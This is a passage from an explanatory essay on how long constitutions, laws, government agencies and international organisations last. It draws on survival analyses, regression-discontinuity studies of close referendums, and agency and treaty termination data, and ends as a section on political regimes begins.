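The part before the exponential is a baseline risk that can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat. This model was chosen because the risk was found to fall mostly with age. Each $x$ is a feature of the constitution, the country or recent events, and $e^{\beta}$ is its hazard ratio. A model that doesn't assume a shape for the baseline gave roughly the same results.

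| Feature or event | Hazard ratio | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of amendment | 0.05 | Easiest procedure against hardest |
| Level of detail | 0.26 | Longest text against shortest |
| Judicial review of laws | 0.57 | With against without |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 | Defeat against no defeat |
| Coup | 2.21 | Recent coup against none |
| Neighbours' new constitutions | 1.12 | Each one in the past five years |

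The ratios for amendment and detail are large partly because they compare extremes. In a more ordinary comparison, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, while one that is one standard deviation harder to amend has a 13% chance. The harder one has nearly six times the risk of ending each year, since a hazard ratio of $r$ raises the survival probability to the power $r$, and 0.70 to the power 5.7 is about 0.13.

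The book seems to claim a smaller effect of constitutional design than the 2007 draft does. In *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) call the effect almost as dramatic as that of motorcycle helmets, which cut deaths by 39%. In the 2007 draft, going from the harder constitution to the easier one cuts the yearly risk by more than 80%.

Inclusion, the involvement of more groups in making a constitution, is supposed to help it last because people who took part are more likely to defend the result. The research lacked systematic data on who took part in drafting, so it relied on indirect signs, such as whether a referendum or an elected convention approved the text. In the 2007 draft, public approval is associated with longer-lasting constitutions in democracies but not in dictatorships, where referendums confer little legitimacy. There was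 no clear effect of public approval in the 2006 draft. Inclusion is therefore the least well supported of the book's three design features.

More detailed constitutions lasted longer, although the authors had expected them to end sooner because specific commitments date quickly and constrain leaders more. They suggested that a detailed text shows that the parties trusted each other enough to agree on it, gives clear guidance in a crisis, and promises benefits to groups who then want to keep it. These explanations are plausible, but the authors thought of them after seeing the result. *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length* also notes that countries amend longer constitutions more often, which makes the effect of detail hard to separate from that of flexibility.

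Outside events can also end constitutions, though more than half survive even major shocks. The estimated effect of coups is partly a matter of definition, since people who seize power illegally often abolish the constitution as one of their first acts. Three new constitutions in neighbouring countries within five years would raise a constitution's risk of ending by about 40%. Imitation could explain this. Hugo Chávez credited Colombia's reform of 1990–91 as an inspiration for Venezuela's 1999 constitution, which encouraged calls for reform in Ecuador and Bolivia. But neighbours also share economic and political crises, so they might replace their constitutions at similar times without copying each other.

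### How rigid rules can backfire

Elkins and colleagues explain the effect of amendment rules by considering a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. The leader can obey the constitution, change it by amendment or reinterpretation, or get rid of it. Making amendment harder makes getting rid of the constitution more attractive.

Latin American countries have amended their constitutions to loosen presidential term limits, replaced their constitutions, or kept the limits. In the 1990s and later, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia won amendments that let them run again, and their constitutions survived. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments through their legislatures, so they oversaw new constitutions that extended the presidential term. Mexico's one-term limit has held since 1917, and one explanation is the constitution's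 legitimacy.

These cases support the claim that being easy to change can help a constitution last, which is narrower than the usual lesson that entrenching a rule too firmly can shorten its life. Brazil's constitution survived because it was easy to change, though it lost its old term limit. The survival data track whole constitutions, so they can't show how long any single rule would have lasted under a different amendment procedure.

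Making a rule hard to amend can backfire if its opponents respond by replacing the whole constitution. Suppose that opponents of a term limit succeed in removing it in half of their attempts if amendment is easy and in 10% if it is hard. The hard procedure protects the limit better unless more than 44% of the failed attempts lead to a new constitution without the limit. Even below that rate, each replacement puts every other rule in the constitution at risk, including rules that nobody wanted to change.

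The 2006 draft also predicts that constitutions that are too easy to amend will end early because they give politicians no stable rules to rely on, so the best level of flexibility should lie in the middle. It tests this by adding the square of the amendment rate to its model. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the risk of ending is lowest at about 0.4 amendments a year and rises on either side. But the standard error of the squared term is almost as large as the estimate, so the data are consistent with no rise in risk at higher amendment rates. The draft concludes that the greater danger to rigid constitutions hid any such effect.

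### Norway and the United States

Countries wrote 37 constitutions between 1789 and 1814, and only those of the United States and Norway are still in force. Ginsburg and Melton consider the Norwegian constitution a better model for one meant to last, mainly because it is easier to change. Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published their paper, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

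In Norway, an amendment must be proposed in one parliament and then win two thirds of the votes in another after a general election. Norwegians have passed 316 amendments in 67 years of amending, according to Ginsburg and Melton's paper. Norway adopted its constitution in May 1814 and first changed it within months, to fit the union it accepted with Sweden. Later amendments ended a ban on Jews entering the country in 1851 and, by 1913, had extended the vote from property holders and civil servants to all adults over 25. In 2014 Norway added a bill of rights, as *Developments in Norwegian Constitutional Law* describes.

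Norway also does fairly well on the other two design features. Local parishes elected the assembly that wrote the constitution, and 37 of its 112 members were peasants. Only three of the 37 constitutions written by 1814 were longer. We therefore can't tell from this case which feature mattered most. The flexibility of the amendment procedure is also debatable, since two thirds is the most common threshold in the world and the compulsory election delays amendments. Agreement between Norway's parties may explain its many amendments as much as its rules do.

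The US Constitution does badly on all three features. A small group wrote it, it is short, and it is very hard to amend. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked at 117 and lived to 122. One exception doesn't refute a statistical tendency, but this one is extreme. If a constitution has a 13% chance of lasting fifty years and its risk of ending stays constant, its chance of lasting 225 years is about one in 10,000. A risk that fell over time would improve those odds, and so would the country's wealth. The Supreme Court probably also helped by reinterpreting a text that politicians could rarely amend. Norway's Supreme Court has provided some of the same help. It was the second in the world to review legislation, according to *Norway's Constitution in a Comparative Perspective* (2019).

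The Dutch constitution is harder for the theory to explain. It dates from 1815, and Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *The Netherlands Constitution*, report that most analysts consider it relatively rigid. It also forbids courts to strike down laws as unconstitutional. The Dutch have amended it in only 23 separate years, compared with 77 for Norway in this paper's count, but they change about 12 provisions at a time, while Norwegians change about 4. The constitution also leaves many questions to ordinary legislation, so parliament can adapt without amending it.

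Rigid constitutions are common among the oldest. Only fourteen national constitutions have reached the age of 100, and five of them belong to countries on the earlier list of eight whose constitutions scholars ranked among the hardest to amend: the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia and Switzerland. These cases show that a rigid constitution can last a long time in a stable country. They don't overturn the survival study, because scholars who rank amendment procedures tend to choose established democracies, and their lists rarely include rigid constitutions that ended early.

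### Whether stability explains both

Amendable constitutions may last because they tend to belong to stable countries. If rival parties trust each other, they can agree on amendments and have little reason to write a new constitution. Elkins and colleagues control for wealth, ethnic diversity, democracy and the age of the state, but they have no direct measure of trust between parties.

Their measure of flexibility raises another problem. The 2006 draft used the actual amendment rate, which depends on many of the same conditions as replacement. The 2007 draft estimates how each part of the written procedure affects the chance of an amendment, then predicts how often an otherwise average country would amend its constitution under each procedure. This works only if written procedures affect amendment. Ginsburg and Melton's later study of 790 constitutions, described in the previous section,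 found no significant effect. If that is right, the 2007 score doesn't measure how easily countries amend their constitutions, and its link with survival needs another explanation. If Tsebelis is right that the rules matter, the survival result is easier to believe.

*An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) adds geography, ethnolinguistic and genetic diversity, and historical legacies to the earlier model. These factors could affect both a country's amendment rules and how long its constitutions last, so leaving them out could make the rules look more important than they are.

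### How much of the old text remains

Replacing a constitution doesn't necessarily undo its main effects. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutional texts on 92 attributes and found an average correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced. The correlation between texts before and after a year of amendments was 0.98.

The 0.53 is a correlation, not the share of provisions that carried over. Two unrelated constitutions might also have a sizeable correlation, because drafters borrow from the same models. Without knowing how strongly unrelated constitutions correlate, it is hard to say how much a new constitution inherits from the one it replaces. Replacing a constitution may also leave the way a country is governed unchanged. The Dominican Republic reportedly remained consistently authoritarian while it went through its 29 constitutions.

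Amendments can also add up to a new constitution. If the text after each year of amendments had a correlation of 0.98 with the text before, and the changes compounded, the correlation with the original would fall to 0.53 after about 31 such years. Norway has amended its constitution in more than twice that many years. The calculation is crude, because later amendments often revise the same articles, but Norway's present constitution could easily differ more from its 1814 text than a typical replacement differs from its predecessor. The Dutch changed 114 provisions in 1848 alone, and some scholars consider the result a separate constitution, which would mean the Netherlands' 1815 constitution lasted 33 years rather than 200.

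## Whether laws outlast the support that passed them

A legislature can usually repeal an ordinary law with the same simple majority that passed it. In 2023, Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford University, tracked more than 800 US state policies that voters had narrowly accepted or rejected in referendums since 1900. He found that the result of one close vote still made a large difference to whether a state had the policy a century later. If laws lasted only as long as their support, the result would matter little after a few decades, because states would have adopted popular policies anyway and repealed unpopular ones.

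### Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses

Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would reveal little about the effect of passing. A measure that wins 70% of the vote is more popular than one that wins 30%, so it is more likely to be in force decades later even if passing the first vote has no lasting effect.

Freitas-Groff uses regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. If a fishing ban gets 50.4% of the vote in one state and a similar ban gets 49.6% in another, a storm on polling day or a popular candidate elsewhere on the ballot could have swapped the results. Because the outcomes of such close votes are nearly random, measures that barely passed should resemble measures that barely failed, and any later difference between the two groups is an effect of passing. Freitas-Groff includes measures that finished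 within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which is usually 50%.

Even in this narrow band, a measure with 52% support is slightly more popular than one with 48%. To account for this, researchers fit a separate line or curve to the cases on each side of the cutoff, extend both to the cutoff, and measure the jump between them.

The method works only if cases near the cutoff are alike and nobody can push a result just over it. Researchers can partly check both conditions. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the same method to local votes on preserving land. Places that narrowly passed a measure were socially and economically similar to places that narrowly rejected one, and results did not bunch suspiciously just above the cutoff. A more traditional comparison, which didn't focus on close votes, gave results that differed by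 a factor of about ten.

### A century after the vote

In Freitas-Groff's data, just under 80% of narrowly passed policies are in force 100 years later, compared with just under 40% of narrowly failed ones. Counterfactual persistence, the difference between the two, is therefore about 40 percentage points. A survival study would report about 80% because it would track only the policies that passed.

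Out of 100 policies that passed narrowly, about 20 are no longer in force after a century. About 40 are in force but would have been even if they had lost the first vote, because their supporters would have won eventually. The remaining 40 are in force only because they won the first vote. This split assumes that losing the first vote never helps a policy in the long run.

The gap between winning and losing policies starts at 100 points, because only the winners take effect, and shrinks by about 60 points over the century. About 20 of those points come from the loss of winning policies. The other 40 or so come from the later adoption of losing ones, which a study that counted only repeals would miss.

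The gap shrinks mostly in the first few decades, because the losing measures that eventually pass tend to do so early. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years. If the effect kept halving at that pace, 25 points would be left after a century, not 40. Sorting may explain some of the slowdown, as it can for constitutions. Some losing measures have determined supporters who soon try again, and once those measures have passed, nobody is pursuing most of the rest.

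Freitas-Groff estimates that passing gives a policy at least 100 extra years in force, on average, but this relies heavily on extrapolation. If passing raises the chance that a policy is in force by 50 percentage points after 50 years and 40 points after 100, the first century contributes at most about 60 extra years, and the rest must come from years that nobody has observed yet. The 100-year result can only come from measures that went to a vote before the mid-1920s. The shorter-term results draw on more recent votes and are similar, with an effect above 40 points after 20 years and after 40, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*.

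Even the observed part of the effect lasts much longer than many campaigners had assumed. In the online post *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023), Freitas-Groff notes that estimates of a campaign's value often treat passing a policy as bringing it forward by a set number of years, typically about five. He considers that figure too low by more than a factor of ten. When a reader objected that a policy may stop mattering while it is still in force, he replied that he could see using 50 to 100 years instead of the 150 or so that his results seem to suggest.

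The 40-point figure may also understate what a campaign achieves if nobody else would have taken up the cause, because it compares winners with losers, some of whose supporters tried again. Freitas-Groff removes the effect of those later attempts using a method from research on school bonds and gets about 60 points. This assumes that winning on a later attempt has the same long-run effect as winning on the first.

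### Why so few people try again

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention. They tend to put a measure on the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then returns to normal. After that, people don't get round to repealing a measure they opposed or reproposing one they supported. Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a summary of his dissertation, describes a game-theoretic model of this in which political interest varies over time.

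His data somewhat support this explanation. Policies persist less if they affect more people directly, if they had more news coverage before the election season, or if there was reason to expect continued interest after the vote. But the differences are modest, so either attention explains only part of the persistence or these are rough measures of attention.

A rival explanation is that policies create their own supporters, as Social Security is usually thought to have done. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people changed their minds in response to a policy or that policies built up support over time. This suggests that the typical state law lasts for some other reason. The finding may not apply to Social Security, since few state ballot measures send money to so many people.

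If Freitas-Groff is right, most of these policies last because people rarely try to reverse them, not because they are very entrenched. A well-organised group that wanted to repeal one might succeed quickly. He concludes that small numbers of people greatly influence policy by choosing which changes to pursue.

He also concludes that many policies are in force, or not, for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want. This follows fairly directly from the method, because the two groups of policies had almost equal support at the start, so voters' views can't explain why one group is so much more likely to be in force. How much harm this does is less clear. A close vote disappoints about half of the voters whatever the result, so a policy that stays in force despite a slight majority against it leaves only a few more people dissatisfied. The mismatch is serious when opinion later shifts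 decisively and the policy doesn't change.

Persistence seems to be weaker where there is room to negotiate. A state can set a tax at many different rates, so supporters of a failed tax can propose a lower one later. Freitas-Groff finds that failed taxes and failed bills in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. If a weaker version counts as the same policy, the effect of the first vote might disappear over time, though that vote could still affect how strong the policy is.

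### How widely the result holds

Most of these policies do not seem to last merely because they are too trivial to repeal. Freitas-Groff rated each policy's importance on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of its effect on public finances, but neither predicted how well a policy persisted. He then excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, in case they made persistence look higher than it was. Estimated persistence rose instead, because states often repeal obsolete laws. The results were similar across policy topics and political leanings, and the difficulty of getting a measure onto a state's ballot made little difference.

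Freitas-Groff counts a policy as in force if some version of it is, which should catch close substitutes but could miss looser ones. For example, if voters reject an animal welfare measure, the state might later pass a different law that shrinks the farming industry. He suspects this is a small problem, because policies on topics with more possible substitutes don't persist noticeably less. He found only slight signs that passing a policy leads to stronger versions of it or to a backlash. He didn't test whether passing one policy affects others in the same field, and he has too few cases on any single subject to say whether, for instance, pollution rules persist more or less than other laws.

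Close votes may not be typical either, since a measure that wins easily probably has supporters who would have tried again after a defeat. One test is to look at states that require a supermajority, where a measure can fail with well over half of the vote. The results there look similar, with some sign that losing measures are more likely to pass within the next decade. In a later version of the paper, Freitas-Groff simulated voter initiatives and found that, for those with more than 55% support, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after 100 years.

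He found a similar pattern for bills in Congress, state legislation and referendums in other countries. Those samples are much smaller and cover shorter periods, so the 40-point figure is better established for US state referendums than for laws in general. The 2023 results also came out before peer review, because the study was his job market paper, which new economists use to apply for academic posts and usually submit to journals later.

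State politics have also changed since most of these votes. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied how 602 state policies spread from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000, the best predictors of a state adopting a policy were adoption by nearby states and by states with similar voter preferences. Since then, the best predictor has been adoption by states under the same party's control. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is an example. States joined the original programme in the 1960s almost regardless of how they voted, but the expansion under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 spread mainly to Democratic states.

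If parties now also repeal each other's laws when they take over a state, recent laws may not last as long as older ones. DellaVigna and Kim can't test this because the main database they use doesn't record repeals. Repeals were left out on the grounds that they are rare, which is consistent with Freitas-Groff's findings.

### Second attempts after a narrow defeat

Gill and colleagues examined 1,640 land-preservation referendums held by 1,031 US municipalities between 1988 and 2012, most of them asking voters to approve a bond or a tax. Municipalities where a measure narrowly failed held, on average, about 0.3 more referendums in the next year than those where one narrowly passed. After five years they had held 0.47 more and passed 0.28 more. Second attempts succeeded about half the time.

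The authors take this to mean that nearly half of the towns that lose try again, and that over a quarter eventually win. These estimates are approximate because the figures are differences in the number of referendums. One town can hold several, and towns that won the first time sometimes hold more too.

The narrow losers here caught up faster than those in Freitas-Groff's study, where fewer than 40% of losing policies were in force after a century. Land preservation may have more persistent sponsors than most causes. A local request for money is also easy to repeat. Both studies fit a pattern in which the losing side either tries again soon or mostly gives up.

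Places that lose a vote on conservation funding can try again, but Gill and colleagues report that, on average, they never receive as much funding as places that win at first. Among places that held another vote, those that had lost the first reduced their funding request by about 40% relative to those that had won. But this difference shrinks among close votes, so it isn't good evidence that narrow losers ask for less to win voters over.

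Delay matters even when a measure eventually passes. In *The Effectiveness of Local Conservation Ballots*, Hogan, Frank and colleagues (2025) used birdwatchers' records to study how bird numbers changed after close conservation votes. They found that approving a measure had modest effects, which built up over ten years. If a town approves a measure on its second attempt, five years after its first, those effects therefore start building up five years late.

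### Repeal and revision in Congress

Federal programmes seem less secure than state ballot measures. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) finds that Congress often restructures or terminates them, contrary to the common view that they are almost impossible to end. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, the research covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Changes were more frequent when control of Congress switched parties, and the number of programmes ending rose sharply in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

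The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that, according to this research, a programme has a 4 to 5% chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 34 to 40% of programmes would change substantially or end within a decade.

By comparison, only about 20% of the narrowly passed state policies were gone after a century. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since a restructured programme counts as changed, while Freitas-Groff counts a policy as in force if any version of it remains. Attention probably matters too, because Congress decides the funding of many programmes every year, which gives its members a regular occasion to reconsider them. A state ban can stay in force for decades without another vote.

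Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, use a still broader definition, asking how long a major law lasts before another law strengthens or weakens the original bargain. They argue that this depends partly on the politics when the law passed, especially whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress and how far apart the House and Senate were. Congress changes laws in this way much more often than it repeals them. Each two-year Congress makes tens of thousands of amendments to existing laws, many of which leave a law's main effect in place.

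Repeals of major laws come in bursts. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, which covers 1877 to 2012, finds that repeals are more common when the majority party is ideologically unified and has just come to power after a long time in the minority. Such a party has the votes to repeal laws and has probably built up a list of laws it dislikes. An average yearly hazard hides this pattern. A law that faces a 0.2% risk of repeal in nine years out of ten and an 8.2% risk in the tenth has an average risk of 1% a year, but most of the risk comes with one change of government.

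### Executive orders

Freitas-Groff points to research that found an even lower rate of repeal for US executive orders than he found for referendum policies, even though a president can revoke a predecessor's order without a vote in Congress. The rate may be low partly because many orders deal with administrative details that no later president cares about. He also notes that the research doesn't show counterfactual persistence, because a later president might have issued the same order if the earlier one hadn't.

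Prominent presidential policies can be much less stable. Since 1993, every president who took over from the other party has reversed the previous policy on whether foreign groups that promote abortion can receive US aid. This policy is legally about as easy to reverse as any other presidential directive, but new presidents keep reversing it because both parties' supporters care about it and expect them to act.

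### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This shifts the work from opponents, who would otherwise have to organise a repeal, to supporters, who have to organise a renewal. If laws last mainly because people stop paying attention to them, sunset clauses should make a large difference to how long laws last, because a forgotten law would expire.

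A law that needs repeated renewal has a high risk of lapsing over time, even if each renewal is likely. If a law comes up for renewal every ten years and has an 80% chance each time, it has a 33% chance of surviving five renewals and an 11% chance of surviving ten. To do as well as the narrowly passed state policies over a century, it would need about a 98% chance at each renewal.

Two American laws with expiry dates had different outcomes. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban expired in 2004 because its committed supporters couldn't get a renewal through Congress. The tax cuts of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2010, but Congress extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent. Letting all of the tax cuts lapse would have raised taxes for most taxpayers at once, so both parties had a strong reason to act.

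Comparing the lifespans of laws with and without sunset clauses would be misleading. Legislators may add an expiry date to win over colleagues who have doubts about a bill, and a law that controversial might have ended early anyway. Congress put an expiry date on the 2001 tax cuts partly because Senate rules made it harder to pass cuts that would add to the deficit after ten years. A better test would compare how long laws lasted with and without a sunset clause, using only bills where a close vote decided whether to include one.

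## How often public bodies and treaties are ended

Many laws set up a public body to carry them out, and a government can later abolish that body and hand its work to another. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, found that so few US federal agencies had disappeared that his results seemed to confirm the common opinion that agencies almost never do. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that most of the agencies created since the Second World War were gone.

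### Why the two counts differ

As Lewis describes it, Kaufman's study covered 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, of which 27, or about 6%, had ended. The study would have left out an agency founded in 1930 and abolished in 1950, because it existed in neither year. If that agency had survived until 1973, it would have added to the total but could not have counted as a death.

Comparing lists of agencies from two dates can hide most abolitions. If a government created ten agencies a year for fifty years and abolished 4% of those remaining each year, about 280 of the 500 would be gone by the end. A researcher who compared a list from the first year with one from the last would see the other 220 and conclude that new agencies are never abolished.

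Lewis avoided the problem by listing agencies as they were created. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished agencies, and left out advisory, multilateral and research bodies. Of the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis's article gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his research, also gives 59%.

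His data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so on average about 3.8% of agencies ended each year. If that rate were the same at every agency age, the half-life would be 18 years, close to the figure for national constitutions.

Sampling may not explain the whole gap between 6% and 59%. Kaufman looked only at agencies inside cabinet departments, which may be less likely to be ended than independent ones. Lewis also accepts that agencies created before 1933 may have been more durable than later ones, because more of them were created by statute.

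### What makes an agency harder to abolish

Lewis estimated how several conditions affect the risk that an agency ends in a given year. The hazard ratios below come from the coefficients of his first model.

| Feature or condition | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Created by statute, not by executive action | 0.5 |
| President from a different party than at the agency's creation | 1.7 |
| Same party controls the presidency and Congress | 2.0 |
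| Country at war | 2.6 |
| Agency designed to be temporary | 3.7 |

Congress normally has to act to end an agency that it created by statute, while a president can often end one that a predecessor created without Congress. Lewis adds that statutory agencies win supporters on congressional committees more easily. Kaufman had found no difference between the two types. Some of the difference in Lewis's data may come from selection, since an agency created by statute probably had broad support from the start.

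A change of party matters because an agency's opponents can seldom do much until they win office. The risk of termination is highest when one party controlled the whole government when the agency was created and the other party controls all of it now. Lewis reports that the hazard is 236% higher in this case, apparently because he added the separate percentages. Multiplying the hazard ratios in his second model, which is the correct way to combine them, gives nearly five times the baseline risk. A change in the House majority alone had no clear effect.

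The wartime figure has a different explanation. Presidents reorganise the government to fight a war, so many of these agencies probably ended even though no one objected to their work.

Politicians who expect to lose power sometimes try to insulate an agency from future presidents, for instance by giving its leaders fixed terms. Lewis (2004), in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, argues that insulated agencies last longer than others. If so, the share of agencies that presidents can't easily direct will grow, because the others tend to end sooner.

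Carpenter and Lewis (2004) find in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that an agency's risk of being abolished peaks about five years after its creation, which would give politicians time to learn whether it works. They also find that the risk is lower when the budget deficit is high. This fits their argument that replacing an agency is expensive, though it is not what we would expect if politicians abolished agencies to save money.

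None of these figures separates the chance of an attempt to end an institution from the chance that the attempt succeeds. Republicans tried and failed to abolish the Departments of Commerce, Education and Energy, and Lewis's data record those years simply as survival. *Policy Networks* examines four smaller agencies that Congress tried to end in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment, but the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The article attributes the endowment's survival to its strong network of supporters, which is plausible, but a single surviving agency is weak evidence for that explanation.

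### Dead and dormant international organisations

Scholars of international relations also tended to assume that international organisations rarely end. Creating one takes long negotiations, so its members have reason to keep it even if it is mediocre, and its staff have reason to find new work for it.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) tested this assumption on 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39%, were dead. She counted an organisation as dead if its members dissolved it, let its treaty expire, merged it into another body or replaced it with a successor that had a substantially different mandate or membership. She also counted an organisation as dead if it showed no activity for more than ten years, even if it still formally existed.

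The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, a figure not corrected for censoring. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015. Endings also clustered in certain periods, as repeals of major US laws do. About 29% of existing organisations ended in the 1940s and only 5% in the 1980s.

Organisations with more members were less likely to cease to exist. This doesn't show that recruiting members protects an organisation, because successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them.

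Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, argues that many organisations counted as alive achieve very little. She studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and sorted them into three groups for each year:

- An organisation is alive if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much with each other as expected.
- It is a zombie if it remained active but its members traded less than expected.
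- It is dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or listed it as inactive.

A standard economic model estimates expected trade from the size of the members' economies, the distance between members, and their shared borders, languages and colonial history. Organisations were alive in about 52% of the yearly observations, zombies in 38% and dead in 10%. An organisation can change groups, so these are not shares of the 70 organisations. Gray codes the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, as a zombie from 1994, when its summits stopped, and as alive again in 2013.

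Trade is a reasonable but imperfect test of a trade organisation. Members may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to their organisation, which would make an idle secretariat look active. The test can also make an active organisation look idle. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), founded in 1975, did little to free trade but later developed what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Gray's basic coding ignores such work, although she tries to account for it in further tests.

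Gray finds that organisations are more likely to be alive if their officials can make decisions independently and their headquarters are in cities where people want to work. She measures a city's appeal by the hardship bonus that the US State Department pays staff posted there, which was zero for Brussels and 50% for Freetown in Sierra Leone. If she is right, an organisation can lose its function without anyone deciding to end it, because good candidates stop applying for its jobs.

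### When members leave

A state can often leave a treaty or an international organisation without ending it for the other members, but states rarely do. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified multilateral treaties in the United Nations' collection 74,255 times and left them unilaterally 572 times, or fewer than one exit per hundred ratifications. The low rate doesn't prove that treaties are hard to leave, because states may mostly join treaties that require only what they would have done anyway.

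von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 488 exits from international organisations since 1914 and find that many were temporary. For example, the United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984 and again in 2018. It rejoined both times, and in 2025 it announced a third departure.

Exits have had very different consequences for the organisations themselves. These cases come from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*

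| Organisation | Exit | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | Membership fell from a peak of 58 states to 23 | Dissolved in April 1946 |
| Elbe and Oder river commissions | Germany left in 1936 | Ended |
| African and Malagasy Coffee Organization | Leading members left | Collapsed in 2007 |
| European Union | The UK left in 2020 | Survived, with more public support for integration in other member states |
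| International Criminal Court | South Africa announced its withdrawal in 2016 | Survived |

The same study followed 532 organisations from 1909 onwards and found that exits did not, on average, make an organisation more likely to die. Even the departure of several members had no strong effect. The authors suggest that the states that leave are often those that disagreed most with the rest, so the remaining members may cooperate more easily. But they treat the lack of a statistically significant effect as evidence of no effect. Exits and deaths are both uncommon, so the study could have missed a moderate increase in risk.

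Which member leaves seems to matter more. Organisations were more likely to end after a founding member left, but more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. Some of the organisations that powerful members left then reformed, and some of those members came back. But powerful states may use exit as a bargaining tactic mainly against organisations that are strong enough to be worth reforming, in which case their departure didn't cause the organisations to survive.

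Several large withdrawals have followed. President Trump ordered the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025, and it took effect a year later (United Nations University, 2026). Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, left ECOWAS in January 2025. In February 2025, Trump ordered a review of US membership in every intergovernmental organisation (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). By March 2026, withdrawals from dozens of international bodies had been announced.

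The earlier results give no clear forecast for the WHO, because the United States is both a founding member and economically powerful. They are more worrying for ECOWAS, which lost three founders at once. In both cases the departing states are already no longer members, whatever happens to the organisation, so a treaty that is almost impossible to abolish can still be easy for any one member to leave.

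### When a body's name and its work part ways

After winning Congress in 1994, Republicans tried to abolish three science agencies in the Interior Department: the Bureau of Mines, the National Biological Service and the US Geological Survey. They eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. The Geological Survey survived and took over most of the staff and work of the National Biological Service, which stopped being an independent agency. The Wilson Quarterly nonetheless lists the National Biological Service among the dead agencies in Lewis's study.

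Lewis doesn't count a name change alone, or the transfer of a whole agency to a larger one, as a death. He does count it as a death when an agency's name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued. A death in his data may therefore mean that the government rejected what the agency did, or that it reorganised how the work is done.

The work of international organisations also often continues after they end. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) traces what happened to 26 major organisations after they ended. Other institutions fully replaced nine of them and took over some of the functions and assets of another twelve. The other five disappeared entirely. The League of Nations ended in 1946, but many of its officials helped design the institutions that followed, and its Geneva headquarters became the UN's second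 seat.

Deciding which organisations had successors is partly a matter of judgement. Dijkstra and colleagues compared two leading datasets and found that they classified about a fifth of the organisations that had ended differently. For example, one records the League of Nations as replaced, while the other records it as ended without a successor.

How death is defined can change the death rate a great deal. Of the 218 dead organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 61 had a successor and 40 merged with or became part of another organisation. If those 101 count as survivors, the share that died falls from 39% to 21%. Counting Gray's zombies as dead would instead raise the dead share of her yearly observations from 10% to 48%.

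A measure of whether a policy lasted should track whether the work continues. It should count zombies, which survive but do little work, as largely reversed, and replaced bodies, whose work continues elsewhere, as largely intact. The organisation still matters, though. Lewis argues that an agency's place in government affects how much influence politicians have over it, so moving its work elsewhere usually changes the policy too. In 1995, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and moved its remaining functions to a new board inside the Department of Transportation.

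## How long political regimes last and how often they are reversed

Constitutions, laws and agencies all depend on a political regime, the formal and informal rules that decide who gets to hold power. A regime can outlast its constitution or its leader. In 1981 Islamic extremists killed Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, hoping to end his secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, another officer from his inner circle, took over and the regime carried on. In Iran and Tunisia, the regime fell with its leader. Protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, and clerics built a very different dictatorship. Similar protests drove out Tunisia's dictator in 2011, and the country moved toward democracy.

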